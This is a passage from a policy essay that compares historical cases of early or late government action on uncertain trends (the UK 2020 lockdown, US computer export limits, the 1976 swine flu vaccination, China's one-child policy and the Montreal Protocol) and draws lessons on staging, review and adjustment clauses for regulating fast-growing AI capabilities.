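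The Inquiry's executive summary went further than Hallett's statement, claiming that modelling "has established" the result. In February 2026 the statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, pointed out in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstates the certainty of a model. It also reported a second problem, which Ferguson confirmed. The model moves both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, but the summary credits the whole reduction to the lockdown. Moving only the lockdown earlier would presumably have saved fewer people.

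In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Covid Inquiry's secretary, replied that the word "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, accuse the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled fact.

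The criticism weakens the number more than the conclusion about timing. A separate model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if all the measures had come a week earlier. It also gives 74% fewer confirmed cases, as expected if cases doubled every 3.6 days and the whole curve moved a week earlier. If cases had doubled every six days, as officials believed, the same shift would have prevented only 55%. So people who underestimated the growth rate also underestimated the benefit of acting a week earlier.

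Neither model shows that an earlier lockdown would have been better in every way. Knock and colleagues warn that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. But in the second model, the country spends 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69. Hallett also thinks that milder restrictions, introduced sooner, might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. If so, the delay made the rule itself more burdensome. The expected-cost formula leaves out this effect because the rule in it is the same whenever it starts.

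### What officials could have known

The best clue came from Italy, where hospital admissions had been doubling every two to three days in late February. On 18 March SAGE judged that British cases were growing at broadly the same rate as Italy's, and that Britain was two to four weeks behind. Anyone who compared the two would have seen that a doubling time of five to seven days was probably too long. Pellis and colleagues think the speed was visible from simple charts, but they warn that early estimates depend heavily on which days the researcher includes.

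SAGE recorded in its minutes of 18 March that reliable data on the measures announced two days earlier would take two to three weeks, too late to guide the next decision.

Better preparation would have helped however fast cases were growing, and it didn't require knowing the growth rate. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" and criticises all four UK governments for failing to plan for a lockdown they might need.

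### US export limits on computers

The United States requires licences to export powerful computers to some countries, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also help design nuclear weapons. From the 1990s until 2006 it measured their power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Makers could calculate this from a machine's design, so the measurement was fairly certain. But officials didn't know how soon other countries would sell equally fast machines, or how much speed a foreign weapons programme needed.

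In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by how much concern they raised. China, Russia and India were in tier 3, and tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. The table combines figures from Congress's auditors (GAO's *Export Controls*, 2002, and testimony by Johnson, 2000) with Commerce Department rules, including the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

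| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 200 | general limit, inferred from GAO's figure for the total rise |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | most exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | most exports, with a higher limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | tier 2 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | tier 2 |
| Fiscal year 2001 | 85,000 | tier 3 |
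| January 2002 | 190,000 | tier 3 |

GAO counts seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years, or about one doubling every ten months. The last four revisions came within 23 months. But according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the increases of August 2000 did not fully take effect until the new fiscal year began in October, because Congress had required a waiting period.

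Ordinary machines soon passed the licensing limits. By 2002 a business server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors reached nearly 190,000 MTOPS, or about 6,000 per processor. One processor was therefore three times as fast as a computer that had needed a licence six years earlier, and five would have exceeded the tier 3 limit of August 2000.

After years of trailing the market, the government moved ahead of it. It justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would be selling these 32-processor servers in early 2002. When GAO asked the companies that May, only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for a higher limit, and officials had not checked it independently. The old limit had placed little burden on exporters. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above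 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

GAO's more serious complaint was that officials had stopped considering what the computers could do. Defense officials said they had based the export limit on the market and on what they thought they could still control. A 2001 study by the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, and the limit for China was by then well above that. The State Department replied that limits no longer worked because buyers could link smaller computers together. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines were not equivalent to a single powerful one, so the government was divided over whether the rule still had a purpose.

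Some of this was foreseeable. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* cites a 1995 Stanford University study that questioned whether the controls could survive advances in computing. An official who plotted performance on a logarithmic scale could have estimated how long any fixed limit would last.

### Why the measure changed in 2006

MTOPS measured how many operations per second a machine could theoretically perform, not how fast it would run a particular program. By 2000, both officials and manufacturers considered it out of date, and GAO recommended that year that the government develop a better measure. A review was under way in 2002 but had no deadline, and the Commerce Department said it needed a change in the law to replace MTOPS.

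The United States also needed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate such controls, to agree to the change. The United States had raised its limit to 190,000 in January 2002 without the group's consent, while the others stayed at 28,000. The group agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April, more than five years after GAO's recommendation. The formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, is a weighted measure of floating-point operations per second, counted in trillions. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) reports that the president justified the formula as more accurate and easier to calculate.

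The limit still became outdated, even with a better unit. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later rule that raised the limit again. The Wassenaar countries had agreed to the increase in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011.

### How far the cases resemble AI

The British error was about as large, in proportion, as the disagreement over AI. Britain's six-day estimate of the doubling time was twice the actual three days, and the seven-month estimate for AI is 1.9 times the 3.6-month one. Suppose the government in the illustrative case plans on seven months, starts its 24-month rule in November 2027 and never revises the estimate. The rule comes into force in November 2029. If the doubling time is really 3.6 months, the trend will have crossed the capability threshold of 2,048 hours 17 months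 earlier, and the best system will have a time horizon of about 54,000 hours, 26 times the threshold.

The lead times are also similar when measured in doublings. Restrictions took two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, or five to seven doublings at three days each. An AI rule that takes 24 months to take effect would come 6.7 doublings later at the fast rate. But British officials corrected their estimate of the doubling time in fewer than two doublings, revising it from five to seven days to three to four days between 18 and 23 March. AI takes about six months to double that many times, and a measurement made that soon could still indicate the wrong trend.

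Officials in 2020 also had better data than AI regulators do. Several countries had the same epidemic at slightly different times, hospital admissions provided a check on test results, and Italy's figures were public. The nearest equivalent to Italy is the models that AI companies use internally before release, and the companies decide how much outsiders see. The danger level was also clearer in 2020, because London had 800 beds, while the 2,048-hour threshold for AI is a judgement that forecasters may revise. Epidemiologists also understood why infections multiply, so they knew that growth would continue until people had fewer contacts or became immune. Researchers don't have an equally reliable account of why AI time horizons double.

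The computer limits most closely resemble the training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Again, the regulated companies know most about what is coming, and governments need to check their predictions before relying on them.

The reasons for updating an AI threshold are different, however. Export controls were meant to preserve an American lead, so restricting a computer achieved little once it was on sale everywhere. An AI system that can do a year of research alone doesn't become safer when five companies have one. Regulators may face pressure to raise a compute threshold as larger training runs become normal, as happened with computers. But a threshold meant to track a particular ability would have to fall as algorithms improve.

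## What happened when governments acted early on an uncertain trend?

In 1976 the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Four years later China limited couples to one child, relying on population projections that ignored a steep fall in births. In 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, 24 countries agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals. The ozone layer is now recovering. All of these governments acted on thin evidence, but they differed in how much they committed to at once and how easily they could change course.

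### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of flu. Laboratories found that he and a few other soldiers had a virus normally seen in pigs, and many scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. Later blood tests suggested it had infected about 230 soldiers. Nobody found an outbreak anywhere else, and scientists could not tell from the virus how deadly it would be. They had detailed knowledge of only three earlier pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

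David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a memo in March calling for a programme to vaccinate the whole country and giving them two weeks to decide. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. The standard account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned. Its closing chapter, *Reflections*, argues that Sencer had tied together two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had to order them quickly, so the decision to make it was arguably urgent, but the decision to inject it could have waited for months.

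Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the vaccine but waited to start mass vaccination until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. No second outbreak came, but vaccination began in October, after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress passed a law to deal with injury claims. In December the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. *Flu Flop*, an opinion piece published the next month in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, put the number of cases at several hundred. Neustadt and Fineberg estimate one death for every two million people vaccinated, or about 20 deaths.

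The suspension also held up ordinary flu vaccine. Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's report that he had to decide, less than two weeks after taking office, whether to release the withheld stocks.

Counting deaths alone, vaccinating in advance is easier to defend than the outcome suggests. At the vaccine death rate given by Neustadt and Fineberg, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. If waiting for a second outbreak led to 20,000 more deaths in a pandemic that bad, vaccinating in advance would save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.5%. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that the states could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had returned, but a fast-spreading flu could infect many people in that time.

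The better argument for holding the vaccine in reserve is that the evidence changed while the government prepared. By October, eight months had passed without a second outbreak, so the chance of a pandemic was much lower than in March. Nobody had said in March how low it would have to fall before the programme should stop. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Almost everyone Sencer consulted had told him that a pandemic was less likely than not.

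Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee on vaccines, had asked in effect what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. He got no answer. Congress's auditors later recommended that the health department set fixed points for re-evaluating such programmes. Sencer objected that officials had already reviewed this one in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that the reviewers had little to check the programme against, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the decision. These included that each person would need one dose, that the eggs would yield plenty of vaccine, that no liability law would be needed, and that vaccination would be finished in three months.

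The committee also left out the cost of a programme if no pandemic came. Reuel Stallones, another member, described its reasoning as a table with four cells: pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm. In the expected-cost rule, this makes the early cost *a* zero. The target quantile *a*/(*a* + *b*) is then also zero, which means acting at once on any risk, however small.

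Acting early did harm beyond the vaccine's side effects. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC had damaged its credibility, so that its next warning might sound like "crying wolf". Officials could have foreseen some of this. Several states suspended vaccination when three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections. But about 5% of Americans over 65 died each year, so among a million vaccinated people over 65, nearly 140 would die each day from unrelated causes. Officials had not prepared the states or the press for such coincidences.

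### China's one-child policy

Around 1980, Chinese officials were worried about a population approaching one billion. Their data were poor because the last census dated from 1964, but the direction of the trend was clear. The total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, had fallen from about 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979. During those years the government ran an often coercive campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children.

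Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance, applied the mathematics of control systems to population. He and his colleagues projected China's population over a century at several constant fertility rates. At about the 1975 rate of three children per woman, China would have over four billion people by 2080. At 2.3, their estimate for 1978, it would have about two billion. With one child per woman, the population would peak at just over one billion early in the 2000s and then shrink to under 400 million by 2080. They judged that China could best support 650 to 700 million people, and recommended one child per couple.

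The arithmetic was sound, but nobody had a good reason to assume that fertility would stay constant. By Song's own figures, fertility had dropped by almost a quarter in three years, and that drop alone halved the projected population for 2080. An error in the assumed birth rate compounds with each generation, just as an error in the assumed doubling time of AI time horizons compounds with each doubling.

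The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who reconstructed how China's one-child policy came about, argues that the computer projections behind it had an authority that social scientists couldn't match. Some social scientists had warned about the effects on rural families. Liang Zhongtang, a scholar in Shanxi province, proposed letting couples have two children, well spaced, instead of one.

Communist Party leaders chose the stricter limit and announced it in an open letter in September 1980. Whyte explains in *Modifying China's One-Child Policy* that the limit was mandatory almost only for city dwellers. In large cities, more than 90% of the children born over the years were only children. By the mid-1980s, most provinces allowed rural couples a second child if the first was a girl.

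Enforcement of China's one-child policy did severe harm. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, and official statistics record over 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. Many parents who were allowed only one or two children wanted a son, and some aborted female fetuses or abandoned daughters. By the early 2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 105.

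Scholars still dispute how many births China's one-child policy prevented. The government says 400 million. Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Yong Cai call that figure a myth because it assumes that the high birth rates of the 1950s and 1960s would have continued, and it counts births avoided in the 1970s, before the policy existed. Fertility fell by about 3 children per woman in the decade before the policy and by about 1.3 in the three decades after, to roughly 1.5, so about 70% of the fall came before it began. Incomes, schooling and city living also rose quickly after 1980, and fertility fell in other countries without birth limits.

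Daniel Goodkind, a US Census Bureau analyst writing independently, defended the official figure in 2017 by comparing China with Vietnam and with 16 countries that the figure's critics had chosen. He concluded that all of China's birth controls since 1971 had left its population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015, and that the one-child policy might account for 400 million of that. Hvistendahl (2017), *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reports that some scholars called for the journal to withdraw the paper. The demographer Zhongwei Zhao objected that the paper didn't adequately separate out the effects of social and economic change, according to a notice, also titled *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, from CEPAR, the Australian research centre where he is an associate.

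The two sides disagree about how fertility would have changed without the policy, which no data can show directly. The closest thing to a test is Yicheng, a county in Shanxi where Liang persuaded the authorities to try his two-child rule from 1985. Its population grew no faster than the country's. That supports the critics, but Yicheng is one rural county, and officials there still enforced the gap between births. Even if Goodkind is right about the numbers, they don't justify the policy, because a reduction in births isn't a benefit in itself and the people who were coerced had no say.

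The policy was also hard to undo. The open letter had suggested that a different policy might be possible in 30 years, but it included no plan for a review and no test for ending the limit. The government built a bureaucracy of several hundred thousand people to enforce the limit, and local governments came to rely on the fines. In the early 1990s, fertility fell below replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keeps a population stable. The government kept the limit in place for over 20 more years, until 2016. After it ended, births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023, and the population has been shrinking since 2022.

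### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Models predicted a slow, modest loss around the world. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s, which no model had predicted. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suggested that the cause was changes in the winds or the solar cycle.

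Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left the hole out of the talks for that reason. They relied on the general theory that CFCs destroy ozone and on measurements of CFCs building up in the air. These gases last a very long time, over 100 years for one of the main ones, so every year of delay added to a stock that nobody could remove.

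The Montreal Protocol's first cuts were partial. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. Article 6 required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. Another clause let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and these adjustments bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment that each country must ratify.

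Evidence against CFCs arrived within weeks of the signing of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Research aircraft flying into the Antarctic ozone hole that month found that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest, and a scientific panel confirmed the link in 1988. In London in 1990, the parties to the protocol agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. The latest full UN assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), lists further changes to the protocol in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2016.

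The 1987 Montreal Protocol was too weak, and its negotiators could not have known by how much. Under its original terms, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising in the twenty-first century. The treaty worked because of its reviews and its adjustment clause.

According to the UN assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. Ozone in the upper stratosphere is recovering, but ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions shows no sign of recovery, although models simulate a small one. The full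 report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

A regulator who judged the treaty by one year's ozone hole could easily reach the wrong conclusion. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), mainly because unusually strong winds around Antarctica trapped cold air over a wider area. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000. The UN's Ozone Secretariat notes that ozone loss inside the hole was less severe than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

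The reviews continue to find problems. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up to make other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Monitoring stations also detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and much of this pollution stopped after investigators traced its source. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties adopted 22 decisions at their meeting in Kigali last month but couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

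### Reversibility, staging and review

| | Swine flu programme | One-child policy | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the government undo it? | It could stop at any time, but not undo an injection | It could lift the limit, but not restore the missing births | Factories could have resumed production |
| Did it act in stages? | No, one decision covered making and using the vaccine | No, though it loosened the rural limit within a few years | Yes, a freeze followed by two cuts |
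| Did it schedule reviews? | No, officials improvised three | No, only a remark about 30 years | Yes, from 1990 and at least every four years |
| What did a mistake cost, or what would it have cost? | About 20 deaths and lost trust in the CDC | Forced abortions and sterilisations, a skewed sex ratio, faster ageing | Money spent on substitutes sooner than necessary |

The clearest reason to act early on ozone was that a mistaken regulation would have been easier to reverse than the effects of waiting. If the chlorine theory had been wrong, industry would have lost some money and could have gone back to CFCs. If governments had waited and the theory was right, the extra gas would have stayed in the air for decades. The same reasoning, known as option value, made it more cautious for China to hold off on a strict birth limit. A two-child limit with a review after five years would have let the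 government tighten the rule later, while the one-child limit removed the chance to learn first whether it was needed.

Staging helps only if evidence arrives between the stages and someone is bound to act on it. Six months passed between the announcement of the swine flu programme and the first injections, and in that time strong evidence emerged that no pandemic was coming. Because Ford had already promised vaccination, acting on that evidence meant publicly reversing a presidential decision. Under Neustadt and Fineberg's trigger, doing nothing would have been the default.

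A government regulating automated AI research could copy the structure of the ozone treaty, but not its four-year review schedule. In the UN assessment's scenario without controls, ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3–3.5% a year, doubling every 20 to 23 years. Four years is about a fifth of that doubling time, so the ozone parties could wait for a meeting to adjust their controls. In the illustrative AI case, a fifth of a doubling takes three weeks at the fast rate and six weeks at the slow one. If an AI rule took effect in December 2028 and was reviewed four years later, time horizons would have doubled 13 times at the fast rate, or seven times at the slow one. The rule would therefore need an adjustment clause that officials can use within weeks, or a trigger that tightens it automatically.

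The treaty also had advantages unrelated to its design. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could develop and sell substitutes. A few companies also train the most capable AI systems, but they have no harmless substitute to sell. Staging and review may therefore do less for AI than they did for ozone.

### What selected cases cannot show

Swine flu, the one-child policy and the ozone treaty are famous because people draw lessons from them, so they can't show how often early action succeeds. Historians write books about a vaccination campaign that turned out to be unnecessary, but seldom about a modest precaution that cost little or one that worked so well that the danger never became visible. A fair count would need a list of every uncertain trend on which governments acted early, whatever the outcome.

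Even three cases picked at random would be weak evidence of how often early action succeeds. If one of the three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The cases of acting too late, Britain's 2020 lockdown and the American computer limits, are not a random sample either, since people remember them for what went wrong.

Judging by results also confuses good decisions with good luck. If swine flu had returned in November 1976, the programme would probably be cited as an example of foresight, despite its missing assumptions and Alexander's unanswered question. The ozone negotiators were lucky too, because the aircraft data could have pointed to winds as the cause of the ozone hole. Historians can more fairly compare how each government prepared for being wrong, since the records show that regardless of the outcome.
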